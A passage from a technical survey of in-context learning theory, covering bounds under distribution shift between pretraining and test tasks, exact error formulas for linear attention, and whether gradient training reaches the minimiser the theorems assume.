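Experiments with simulated effects on real covariates show the same pattern. As the true effect rose from 0.025 to 0.15, coverage fell from 97% to 92% with the new labels and from 100% to 11% with ordinary labels. However, the new labels don't guarantee an accurate variance estimate. In a test where some groups had few treated or few untreated patients, one model's variance estimates averaged a third of the correct value, and its coverage was 71%. Each quantity of interest also needs its own influence function, a requirement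 that Yan and colleagues' method avoids.

The labels remove the prior's influence but not the imitation error, which Zhang again bounds on average over $\pi$. The bound is also loose. With 256 rows, 32,768 pretraining datasets, treatment probabilities of at least 10% and only 1,000 candidate models, its estimation term is about 320 at a confidence level of 95%. For reliable intervals, that term should be well below $V^\star$, which can't exceed 121 here.

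Zhang also gives a version with a guarantee for every task in a class, where outcomes are yes-or-no and patients fall into a fixed number of groups. This version is pretrained on a panel of tasks that covers the class, with the same number of datasets for each task, so no task in the class is rare. This is practical only for small classes. Even with four groups, a task has 15 unknown quantities, and a grid with ten values for each would contain $10^{15}$ tasks.

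## What happens when the new tasks differ from the pretraining tasks?

A hospital's data rarely match the simulated data that a network was trained on, so a useful guarantee has to cover a test distribution $\mu$ that differs from the pretraining distribution $\pi$. In the extreme case, $\mu$ puts all its probability on a single task. Most shifts are milder, and how much they harm performance depends on what has changed.

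Suppose every pretraining task has the form $y = wx$ plus noise, with weights $w$ between −1 and 1 and inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. At test time, three things could be different:

- Weights near 1 may be more common than before, although $\pi$ produces them too.
- The inputs may lie between 2 and 3, with the same weights as before.
- The weight may be 3, which $\pi$ never produces.

If only the task frequencies change, the model receives the same kinds of prompts as in pretraining, but in different proportions. If the inputs change, the Bayes predictor's formula is still right, but pretraining didn't measure the model's error on such inputs. If the new task's weight lies outside the support of $\pi$ (the set of tasks it can produce), even the Bayes predictor is wrong.

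### Reweighting the pretraining tasks

For changed frequencies, Ma and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a few lines. Let $Z_P$ be the model's average squared distance from the Bayes predictor $f_B$ on prompts from task $P$. Its average over $\pi$ is the pretraining error $\mathcal E$. If $\mu$ produces task $P$ a factor $r(P)$ more often than $\pi$ does, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

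$$\mathbb E_\mu[Z_P] = \mathbb E_\pi[r(P)\,Z_P] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_\pi[r(P)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_\pi[Z_P^2]} .$$

The average of $r(P)^2$ is $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$, where $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)$ is the chi-squared divergence. If the regression functions lie between $-B$ and $B$, and we clip the model's predictions to the same range, then $Z_P \le 4B^2$ and the average of $Z_P^2$ is at most $4B^2\mathcal E$. The model's average distance from $f_B$ under $\mu$ is therefore at most $2B\sqrt{(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1)\,\mathcal E}$.

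We still need the model's distance from the true function $g$. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, we get Proposition 2.1 of Ma and colleagues:

$$\text{excess risk under }\mu \;\le\; 4B\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\mathcal E} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f_B - g)^2\big].$$

The proof changes distributions the same way the proof for decisions does, but it reweights each task once instead of multiplying ratios over $T$ actions.

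For example, suppose all test tasks come from one component of $\pi$ that has weight 0.01 and shares no tasks with the rest. These tasks are 100 times as common at test time as in pretraining, so $\chi^2+1 = 0.01\times100^2 = 100$. With $\mathcal E = 10^{-6}$ and $B=1$, the first term is 0.04, or 40,000 times the pretraining error.

Most of that increase comes from the square root. No task is more than 100 times as common as before, so the average distance can't exceed $100\,\mathcal E$, and using this bound directly would give a first term of only 0.0002. The square root also makes further pretraining less effective. If $\mathcal E$ falls in proportion to $1/M$, making the first term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many sequences.

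However, if the chi-squared divergence is all we know about the shift, we can't avoid the square root. Suppose $B=1$ and the model is as wrong as possible, with $Z_P = 4$, on one in four million pretraining tasks and perfect on the others. Then $\mathcal E = 10^{-6}$. If those tasks make up one in 2,000 tasks under $\mu$, the divergence is only about 1, but the average distance rises to 0.002, close to the 0.0028 that the bound allows.

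The divergence can also be very large. If a weight has a standard normal distribution under $\pi$, and $\mu$ shifts its mean by three standard deviations, $\chi^2+1$ is $e^9$, or about 8,100. Shifting the mean of each of 20 independent weights by one standard deviation gives $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If $\mu$ keeps the mean but doubles the variance, the divergence is infinite, even though $\pi$ can produce every weight that $\mu$ can.

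### Adapting to easy and hard tasks

The second term of the bound is the Bayes predictor's own error under $\mu$. Ma and colleagues study it for a mixture $\pi = \sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha\pi_\alpha$ of smoothness levels, with test tasks from a single level $\beta$. They prove that this error is at most a constant times $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ on every function that $\pi_\beta$ can produce. Because this limit holds for each function separately, it also holds for any reweighting of them.

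A bound on the average over $\pi$ would be much less informative. With one input variable and a million examples, the rate gives an error of 0.0001 for $\beta=1$ and 0.000007 for $\beta=3$, ignoring constants. If both smoothness levels are equally common, the average error is about 0.00005, which doesn't show how well the predictor does on the smoother functions.

Not knowing $\beta$ adds little to the Bayes predictor's cumulative loss. By the $\log(1/p)$ argument, it adds at most 4.6 nats in total for a level with weight 0.01, while learning the function itself adds on the order of $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ nats, which grows with $n$.

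For this result to extend to a trained transformer, the first term must also be small. If $\chi^2(\mu,\pi_\beta)$ is at most $s$, then $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$ is at most $(s+1)/\lambda_\beta$. Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that a sufficiently wide transformer with enough pretraining data attains the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for all such $\mu$ at once. The constant is independent of $s$ only because the required width and $M$ grow with $s$, and the theorem does not specify how fast.

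With $n=1000$, $d=1$, $\beta=3$, $s=1$ and $\lambda_\beta = 1/4$, the target error is 0.0027, and the first term stays below it only if the pretraining error $\mathcal E$ is at most $5.6\times10^{-8}$, about 1/48,000 of the target error. When test tasks came from $\pi$ itself, an imitation error as large as the target error was harmless.

A second theorem covers functions of $d$ inputs that depend on only $r$ linear combinations of them. The trained model achieves the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+r)}$ without being given $r$ or the combinations. With ten inputs, $\beta=2$ and 1,000 examples, the rate is 0.004 when $r=1$, compared with 0.14 when $r=10$.

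An estimator designed for $\mu$ might do better than a model pretrained on $\pi$, so Ma and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average error of any estimator, even one that knows $\mu$ exactly. This error is at least $c\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ if no task is more than a fixed number of times as common under $\mu$ as under $\pi_\beta$. Ordinary minimax lower bounds are not enough here because they concern the worst function, while the risk is an average over $\mu$.

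The proof shows that the examples carry too little information for an estimator to find a function close to the true one. A prompt of $n$ examples carries at most on the order of $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ nats of information about the function, but only an exponentially small share of the functions in $\mu$ lie close to any given one. The limit on frequencies excludes cases like a $\mu$ with a single function, where an estimator designed with knowledge of $\mu$ makes no error. Since $c$ may depend on $\mu$, knowing $\mu$ can still reduce the error by a constant factor.

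In simulations by Ma and colleagues, a 24-layer transformer learned functions of five inputs that depend on one linear combination of them, with smoothness 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. It trained on 115 million sequences from 7.2 million functions, with 30 examples in each prompt. For the shifted test, they drew the coefficients of each function's coarsest features from $[0,1]$ instead of $[-1,1]$. If that changes $K$ independent coefficients, then $\chi^2+1 = 2^K$, which is about 1,000 when $K = 10$.

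The error fell as smoothness rose, and it was similar with and without the shift. Its logarithm was roughly linear in $2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, as the theory predicts. This is a weak test of the rate, though, because that ratio only ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 across the four smoothness levels, and $n$ was always 30.

### Moving the inputs

If the new inputs fall in a region that pretraining never covered, the chi-squared divergence between the old and new prompts is infinite. Wakayama and Suzuki instead use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we must move prompts from one distribution to turn it into the other. The distance between two prompts is the average distance between their examples plus the distance between their queries.

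The Bayes predictor is the same function of the prompt before and after the shift, because the inputs alone carry no information about the task. Suppose that moving a prompt by a distance $D$ changes the Bayes predictor's answer by at most $LD$ and the model's answer by at most $\Lambda D$. The difference between the two answers then changes by at most $(L+\Lambda)D$. This difference never exceeds $2B$, so its square changes by at most $4B(L+\Lambda)D$. Averaging over the best pairing of old and new prompts gives the theorem of Wakayama and Suzuki:

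$$\big|\text{Bayes gap after} - \text{Bayes gap before}\big| \;\le\; 4B\,(L+\Lambda)\,\overline W ,$$

where $\overline W$ is the Wasserstein distance averaged over context lengths. The published version also allows answers that change more abruptly, in proportion to a power of the distance.

Suppose the inputs move from $[0,1]$ to $[0.1,1.1]$ and the functions have slopes of at most 1. Each example moves by at most 0.14 and the query by 0.1, so $\overline W \le 0.24$. With $B=L=\Lambda=1$, the Bayes gap changes by at most 1.9, which is a weak bound because the largest possible gap is 4. A shift of 0.001 would lower the bound to 0.019. More pretraining doesn't reduce this term, and $\Lambda$ may be large for a real network. Wakayama and Suzuki suggest limiting the network's sensitivity, for instance by normalising its weight matrices.

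They also say that input shifts affect only the Bayes gap. But the posterior variance changes too, and not because of any fault in the model. In the earlier example with a Gaussian weight and four examples at $x=1$, it is 0.059 for a query at $x=1$ and 0.235 for one at $x=2$.

An input shift can badly affect a model that did well in pretraining. One example is the single linear attention layer studied in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023). With long prompts, the trained layer in effect averages the products $y_jx_j$ and multiplies the result by the inverse of the pretraining inputs' covariance, stored in its weights. Least squares instead uses the covariance of the inputs in the prompt.

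Suppose each example has a single input, with a mean square of 1 in pretraining, and the true weight is 3. The average of $y_jx_j$ is about 3, which the layer multiplies by 1. If the test inputs are twice as large, the average is about 12, so the layer estimates a weight of 12, and more examples don't correct the mistake. Least squares divides by the new mean square of 4 and still gets 3. The two methods agree on long prompts from pretraining, so their pretraining losses are nearly equal on those prompts.

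### An exact formula for shifted tasks

Linear attention is also simple enough that we can calculate the effect of a shift in the tasks instead of bounding it. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear regression with $d$ inputs, each of variance $1/d$, and noise of variance $\rho$. The weight vectors have covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ in pretraining and $C_{\text{test}}$ at test time, and $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{test}}$ are the corresponding average variances per weight.

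With unlimited pretraining tasks and sequences, their result has a simple form. The vector $\frac dn\sum_j y_jx_j$ estimates the weights, with a noise variance of about $(\rho+c_{\text{test}})d/n$ in each direction. The layer can't compute a new fit for each prompt, so it multiplies each direction by a fixed factor

$$s_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{(\rho+c_{\text{train}})\,d}{n},$$

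where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the pretraining tasks in direction $i$, an eigenvalue of $C_{\text{train}}$. Directions in which those tasks vary little shrink almost to zero. If the test tasks have variance $\lambda_i'$ in the same directions, the error is

$$\rho + \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (1-s_i)^2\lambda_i' + \frac{\rho+c_{\text{test}}}{n}\sum_{i=1}^d s_i^2 .$$

The first sum is the alignment measure in this limit. It is large when the test tasks vary most in directions that the layer has learned to ignore.

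The table shows the error for $n=2d$ and $\rho=0.01$, with the directions split into two equal halves. Each pair gives the variances in the two halves, which always average 1.

| Pretraining variances | Test at (1.9, 0.1) | Test at (2, 0) | Test at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| (1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (2, 0) | 0.26 | 0.21 | 1.17 |

A layer pretrained equally on all directions has the same error whatever the test tasks, but on either kind of uneven task, its error is higher than that of a layer pretrained on that kind. In the last row, the layer tested on the other half of the directions does worse than a model that always answers zero, whose error is 1.01, because its predictions omit the directions that matter and include noise from the rest.

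The general formula also accounts for finite data. Let $J$ be the number of distinct pretraining tasks, and suppose $M > d^2$. Define

$$F(z) = \Big[\Big(1-\frac dJ+\frac{dz}{J}m(z)\Big)C_{\text{train}} + zI\Big]^{-1}, \qquad m(z) = \frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\,F(z),$$

which describe how well $J$ sampled tasks reveal $C_{\text{train}}$. Evaluating these functions and their derivatives at $z = \sigma$, and setting $q = (\rho+\sigma-\sigma^2m)/(M/d^2-1)$, the error is

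$$\rho + \frac{(\rho+c_{\text{test}})\,d}{n}\big\{1+(q-2\sigma)m-\sigma^2m'\big\} + \frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\big[C_{\text{test}}\,(qF-\sigma^2F')\big].$$

The final term is the full alignment measure. The formula becomes exact as $d$ grows with $n/d$, $J/d$ and $M/d^2$ fixed. When $M<d^2$, limited data increase $\sigma$, which changes $q$ and the final term.

When $M>d^2$, the easiest test tasks with a given total variance vary only along the strongest pretraining direction. Adding distinct pretraining tasks steadily reduces the error on well-aligned test tasks, but can increase it on poorly aligned ones. With few distinct tasks, it can be better to pretrain on a distribution that differs from the test distribution. In one calculation by Letey and colleagues, concentrating the pretraining tasks more on the main directions lowered the test error, because the model learned a few important directions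 well instead of many poorly. This advantage weakened as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration increased the error.

They also tested the measure on a two-layer softmax transformer, where its rank correlation with the error was 0.99 across many test distributions. A much simpler measure, the trace of $C_{\text{test}}C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$, reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from comparing the variances direction by direction. These tests used pretraining and test covariances with the same eigenvectors.

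### Should pretraining include more unusual tasks?

Pretraining on a wider range of tasks is an obvious precaution against shifts. One way to do this is to choose a $\pi$ with heavier tails, so that extreme tasks are less rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026) analyse this choice in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*

For an exact Bayesian learner, the average divergence between the true task $\theta^\star$ and a task drawn from the posterior after $n$ examples is at most a constant times $\log\{1/\pi(\theta^\star)\}/n$, plus a term of order $(\log n)/n$ that depends little on the prior. Here $\pi(\theta^\star)$ is the prior density at the true task. When the true task is five standard deviations from the prior's centre, $\log\{1/\pi(\theta^\star)\}$ is 13.4 for a normal prior and 7.0 for a Student's $t$ prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. At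 ten standard deviations, the values are 50.9 and 9.7.

In the earlier example with nine noisy readings and $\theta=5$, replacing the normal prior with this Student's $t$ prior cuts the pull towards zero from 0.5 to about 0.09. The expected squared error falls from 0.34 to about 0.12, close to that of the plain average.

But heavier tails make pretraining less reliable. A finite sample may contain too few extreme tasks, or a few that dominate the loss. Azizian and Hasan bound the difference between the loss on fresh tasks and the pretraining loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. When $\delta$ is small, the bound includes a factor $\delta^{-1/q}$, where $q$ is now the number of finite moments of $\pi$. For $\delta=0.001$, this factor is about 2 if $q=10$ and about 32 if $q=2$, the value for the Student's $t$ prior above. This comparison is rough because other constants in the bound also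 depend on $q$.

Their experiments support the trade-off. They trained transformers on linear regression with normal and Student's $t$ priors of equal variance, then moved the centre of the test tasks away from zero. With a fresh task at every training step, the normal prior had the lowest error under small shifts, and heavier-tailed priors had the lowest error under large ones. The heavier-tailed priors lost this advantage when there were few pretraining tasks. Each reported error is the lowest at any position in the prompt, and a user couldn't identify that position in advance, but the average error over the prompt followed a similar pattern.

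### Tasks that pretraining never produces

Heavy tails help only if $\pi$ gives the true task some probability. In the example with weights between −1 and 1, suppose the true weight is 3. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates near 1, the closest weight that $\pi$ allows. At $x=1$ the Bayes predictor then predicts about 1 instead of 3, a squared error of about 4 that more examples don't remove. Without noise, no pretraining task could produce the prompt, so the posterior would be undefined.

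The chi-squared bound and the $\log(1/p)$ bound are both infinite when the new tasks fall outside the support of the pretraining distribution. An argument based on Wasserstein distance could still keep the model close to the Bayes predictor, but this doesn't help when the Bayes predictor is wrong. Ma and colleagues list a change of support among the cases where fine-tuning may still be useful. If a model with fixed weights succeeds on tasks where the Bayes predictor is wrong, it must be departing from that predictor, and we can't infer how from a small pretraining error.

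Some trained transformers succeed on tasks that differ from their pretraining tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear regression with ten inputs and weight vectors of length 1. The pretraining vectors all lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, so they formed a cap on a sphere. After training, each model received prompts of 50 examples from tasks all over the sphere.

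With narrow caps, the models did well inside the cap and poorly outside it. Once $\phi$ reached about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. With noise of variance 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°. Models with two, three and ten layers had the same threshold. Similar transitions appeared in a classification problem and in regression on the outputs of small neural networks.

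Goddard and colleagues conclude that the models beat the Bayes predictor outside the cap. They assume that the Bayes predictor uses the task in the cap closest to the true one. This can overstate its error, because a posterior mean averages several tasks and may lie inside the sphere. For a 120° cap and a task directly opposite its centre, the closest tasks have an error of 1, while their average has an error of 0.25. The transformers' error was near zero in the noiseless case, so the conclusion still holds for wide caps.

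One possible explanation is that specialising to a wide cap barely improves performance on the pretraining tasks. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere, so a rule that works everywhere does almost as well on those tasks as one specialised to the cap. On longer prompts, models pretrained on wide caps performed much like least squares, which ignores the prior. Models pretrained on narrow caps beat least squares on short prompts by using what they had learned about the cap, but failed outside it. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, and the threshold was still near 120°.

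The number of pretraining tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the width of the cap the tasks came from and the number of distinct tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it, but only those trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere.

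Varied pretraining tasks may not be enough if they leave out whole directions. Goddard and colleagues contrast their results with those of Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), whose transformers failed when the test weights were orthogonal to the pretraining weights. The linear attention layer pretrained on half the directions fails in the same way. Tasks from a wide cap still vary in every direction, even though the cap leaves out part of the sphere.

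## Does gradient training find the model the theorems assume?

Most of the bounds so far concern the empirical risk minimiser, but training may not find it. An optimiser such as AdamW starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. Because the loss is not convex in the weights, this process can stop at weights that do not give the lowest loss.

### How close to the minimum is close enough?

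The theorems usually allow for imperfect training through a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ on the training loss, which adds a term of the same order to the bound. Ching and colleagues allow a tolerance as large as the target error, which is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. With constants set to 1, this is 0.01 for $\alpha = d = 1$ and $n = 1000$.

The intervals of Yan and colleagues are more sensitive to $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. For random tasks, it only has to tend to zero, and a value of 0.01 would allow a bias of about 0.1 standard errors. For one fixed task, it must be of order $n^{-K/2}$. In the earlier example with prior complexity $K = 5$, that is about $3\times10^{-8}$, which is less than the spacing between single-precision numbers near 1.

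We can't determine from the training loss alone whether a model meets the tolerance. In the earlier case with a Gaussian weight and four examples, a model that returns the average answer has a loss of 0.3125, and the Bayes predictor has a loss of 0.3088. If training levels off at 0.3125, we can't see from the loss curve that a lower loss is possible. Knowing the Bayes predictor's loss isn't enough either, because a large network may be able to fit the noise in its training data. The lowest attainable training loss could then be close to zero, and a good model would miss the tolerance by a wide margin.

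For guarantees like that of Ching and colleagues, we can avoid the unknown minimum. The proof uses it only to compare the trained model with a fixed competitor, and the target algorithm $A$ can be that competitor. If training always ends with a loss no higher than that of $A$ on the same prompts, the earlier argument gives

$$\mathbb E\,R(\hat f) - R(f_B) \le 2\{R(A) - R(f_B)\} + \frac{43B^2(\log\mathcal N+1)+12B}{M} .$$

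Anyone can make this comparison by running local polynomial regression on the pretraining prompts. But it doesn't help with the intervals of Yan and colleagues, because those require predictions close to the posterior mean, and a model can outperform local polynomial regression without meeting that requirement.

On synthetic tasks with a known Bayes predictor, there is a more direct test. The mean squared difference between $\hat f$ and $f_B$ on fresh prompts estimates the whole pretraining error, with no covering number involved. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, use two such predictors for linear regression. One is ridge regression, for Gaussian task weights. The other is for tasks from a finite list $w_1, \dots, w_J$ with noise of variance $\rho$, and uses the average of the $w_j$, each weighted in proportion to

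$$\exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w_j\cdot x_i)^2\Big\}.$$

Such tests measure average errors well but reveal little about rare failures. If a model passes on all $N$ fresh datasets, its failure rate could still be as high as $3/N$ at 95% confidence. In the example with one fixed task, the model could fail on at most one in three billion datasets, so confirming this would take about nine billion datasets with no failures.

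### Two weights are enough to stall

A linear attention layer with one input shows how training can stall. Suppose the inputs and the task's weight $w$ are standard normal and there is no noise. The layer multiplies the average of $y_jx_j$ by two trained weights, $u$ from the values and $v$ from the keys and queries, and predicts $uv\,x\,\frac1n\sum_j y_jx_j$. Half its mean squared error is

$$L(u,v) = \tfrac12\big\{G\,(uv)^2 - 2uv + 1\big\}, \qquad G = 1 + \frac2n .$$

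The loss is a parabola in the product $uv$, with its minimum at $uv = 1/G$, but it isn't jointly convex in $u$ and $v$. The gradient is zero at $u=v=0$, where the loss is 0.5, although the minimum for $n=10$ is 0.083.

Training that starts near this point can appear to have converged long before it has. With $u=v=0.0001$ and a step size of 0.01, the loss stays within 1% of 0.5 for about 650 steps, then falls almost to the minimum over the next 500. If $u$ and $v$ start with equal size and opposite signs, both shrink to zero and the layer outputs zero for every prompt. From any other start, training eventually reaches the minimum if the steps are small enough.

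### Linear attention reaches its global minimum

In an experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, a trained linear attention layer matched their hand-built gradient step almost perfectly, which was early evidence that training finds a good solution. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* then identified the minimum of the loss for inputs with equal variance in every direction, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) did so for more general inputs, where the step size becomes a matrix. These results do not show whether training reaches the minimum.

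Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does, for noiseless linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They analysed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over infinitely many tasks. Their starting weights avoid the bad case above. The value weight and the key–query matrix start with equal size $\sigma$ and compatible signs, and all other weights start at zero. The size must also satisfy $\sigma^2\|G\|\sqrt d < 2$, where $\|G\|$ is the largest eigenvalue of

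$$G = \Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{n}\,I$$

and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. With 20 inputs of variance 1 and 40 examples per prompt, $\sigma$ can be as large as 0.54. They leave other random starts open.

Given a prompt with $k$ examples, which may differ from the pretraining length $n$, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat f(D_k, x) = x^\top G^{-1}\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k y_jx_j .$$

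If $n$ and $k$ are both large, $G$ is close to $\Sigma$, which gives the long-prompt rule described earlier. For shorter pretraining prompts, $G^{-1}$ also shrinks the estimate by a fixed amount. The error is of order $1/k + 1/n^2$. The $1/n^2$ term comes from this shrinkage and remains however long the test prompt is.

With 20 inputs and $n=40$, the layer multiplies the average by 0.66. On infinitely long test prompts, this leaves an error equal to 12% of the answers' variance. Pretraining on prompts of 400 examples would reduce this error to 0.25%.

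Training reaches the global minimum here, but the layer still predicts poorly. On prompts of 40 examples, it leaves 34% of the variance unexplained, while least squares recovers the weights exactly. All of that error is approximation error, which also causes the layer's failure under shifted inputs. When Zhang and colleagues varied the input covariance between pretraining prompts, gradient flow reached a global minimum, but the layer still failed.

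### How many tasks does stochastic gradient descent need?

Real training uses finitely many tasks. In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) analyse stochastic gradient descent that takes one step on each of $M$ tasks and gradually reduces the step size. They replace the layer's separate weights with a single $d\times d$ matrix that multiplies the average of $y_jx_j$. This makes the loss convex, so training can't stall as it did in the two-weight example. They leave the original, non-convex version for future work.

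The matrix has $d^2$ entries, so we might expect $M$ to grow like $d^2$. Their bound on the excess loss instead has two parts. The first is the error that gradient descent would leave even with unlimited data, and it falls exponentially. The second comes from the randomness of the tasks and is proportional to $D_{\text{eff}}\log M/M$, where

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i,j}\min\Big\{1,\ \Big(\frac{\gamma_0\,\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j\,M}{\log M}\Big)^2\Big\} .$$

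Here $\gamma_0$ is the initial step size, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$, and $\tilde\lambda_j$ is the mean square of the prompt average in direction $j$. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ roughly counts the entries that training can fit in $M$ steps. An entry for two directions with little variation hardly moves from its starting value of zero, so it picks up little random error. Leaving it near zero also adds little prediction error, because the entry barely affects the predictions.

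If the inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions, $D_{\text{eff}}$ reaches $d^2$ and the expected growth appears. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, the excess loss is of order $(n^2 + \log^2 M')/M'$ for any $d$, where $M' = M/\log M$. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 with ten-example prompts then takes about 250,000 tasks, compared with about 17 million when the inputs vary equally in 100 directions.

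A covering-number bound like Bai and colleagues' depends on the number of weights in both cases. Wu and colleagues' analysis is sharper because it is specific to this training procedure, rather than covering every model in the class.

They also compare the fully trained layer with the best ridge regression. The two errors agree up to a constant factor when test prompts are about as long as pretraining prompts. This doesn't contradict the 34% in the earlier example, because their comparison requires the noise to be at least comparable to the signal. On shorter test prompts, the layer can have a larger error than ridge regression. If the input variances decay like $i^{-2}$, pretraining on prompts of 1,000 examples and testing on prompts of 100 gives about three times the error of ridge regression, again ignoring constants.

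### Exact error curves, and a peak at $M = d^2$

Lu and colleagues calculate the error rather than bound it, for nearly the same layer, with inputs that have equal variance in every direction. They take the same limit as Letey and colleagues, with $n/d$, $J/d$ and $M/d^2$ fixed as $d$ grows. They use these scales because it takes about $d$ examples to estimate $d$ weights, about $d$ tasks to learn in which directions tasks vary, and about $d^2$ sequences to fit $d^2$ entries. The loss is quadratic in the matrix, so they find its minimum with a formula instead of gradient descent. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with $d = 100$ closely match the predicted curves.

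With many distinct tasks and very long prompts, the error depends only on $\tau = M/d^2$ and the noise variance $\rho$. It is $1-\tau+\rho/(1-\tau)$ for $\tau<1$ and $\rho\tau/(\tau-1)$ for $\tau>1$. For $\rho=0.01$ and $d=100$, this gives:

| Pretraining sequences $M$ | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 1.01 |
| 10,100 | 1.01 |
| 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 |

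At 9,900 sequences the layer fits its training data perfectly, yet it does no better on new tasks than a model that always answers zero. Its matrix has just enough free entries to fit the noise exactly, but only if they take extreme values. A ridge penalty on the matrix lowers the error on new tasks, even though it raises the training loss. So training that stops short of the minimum, leaving a positive $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, can produce a better model.

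Lu and colleagues found similar peaks in small softmax transformers trained with the optimiser Adam. The peak occurred at a value of $M$ that grew roughly like $d^2$, with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13. They don't expect such peaks when every training step uses fresh data, as is nearly the case for large language models.

Their other main result concerns task diversity. Suppose we measure how much worse the layer does on new tasks than on its pretraining tasks. When $M/d^2$ and $n/d$ are both large, the difference tends to

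$$\Big(1-\frac Jd\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\frac{M}{nd}\Big)$$

for $J<d$, and to zero for $J>d$. With $d=100$, $\rho=0.01$ and $M=0.2\,nd$, it is 0.50 for 50 tasks, 0.10 for 90 and zero for more than 100.

The factor $1-J/d$ is the average share of a new task's variance that lies in directions the pretraining weight vectors don't span. With 50 weight vectors in 100 dimensions, that share is half, and pretraining provided no information about those directions. Once the pretraining tasks span every direction, the layer can handle new tasks.

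The Bayes predictor for the finite list, by contrast, keeps pulling its estimate towards tasks on the list. Lu and colleagues argue that this predictor would do well on new tasks only if the list grew exponentially with $d$. The linear layer can't store such a list, and the resulting approximation error relative to the Bayes predictor allows it to generalise. A similar transition appears in nonlinear transformers, even though they could store the list.

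### Softmax attention, more layers and nonlinear tasks

Softmax attention is harder to analyse, but with Gaussian inputs it approaches a linear function of the query as the prompt grows. It gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(a\cdot x_j)$, where the vector $a$ depends linearly on the query. Multiplying a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ by this exponential produces a Gaussian with mean $\Sigma a$, so the weighted average of the inputs tends to $\Sigma a$.

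*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) shows that the gradients converge too and the approximation holds throughout training. Zhang and colleagues' convergence result then carries over to one softmax layer, up to an error that vanishes as prompts get longer. The analysis still assumes unlimited pretraining tasks.

The required prompt length depends on how selective the attention is. If the scores $a\cdot x_j$ have standard deviation $s$, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of $n e^{-s^2}$ examples. For $n=1000$, that is 368 examples when $s=1$ and less than one when $s=3$. Local regression needs selective attention, so a linear approximation is unlikely to describe how a transformer learns it.

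*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses a simplified linear attention model with several layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent. When inputs and tasks vary equally in all directions, training succeeds with the number of prompts and the number of examples per prompt both proportional to $d$. The final loss of a model with $L$ layers matches that of $L$ gradient steps with the best step size.

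Training can also succeed on a nonlinear task. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that training a single softmax layer converges at an exponential rate, although the loss is not convex. The proof establishes a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, meaning the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss, so training can't stall above the minimum. In the two-weight example, the squared length is exactly $2G(u^2+v^2)$ times the excess loss, so the inequality holds as long as the weights stay away from zero.

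The layer learns from the output of a gradient-descent teacher instead of held-out answers, and it can't copy this teacher exactly. It learns normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient. So even when training provably succeeds, the model may run a different algorithm from the one that produced its labels.

Other results give less assurance that training finds the assumed model. For decision problems, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves convergence only for linear attention trained by gradient flow from a start near the optimum. According to *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (2024), when transformers learn to predict the next symbol in random binary sequences, gradient flow ends at either a global or a local minimum, depending on the initial weights and the data.

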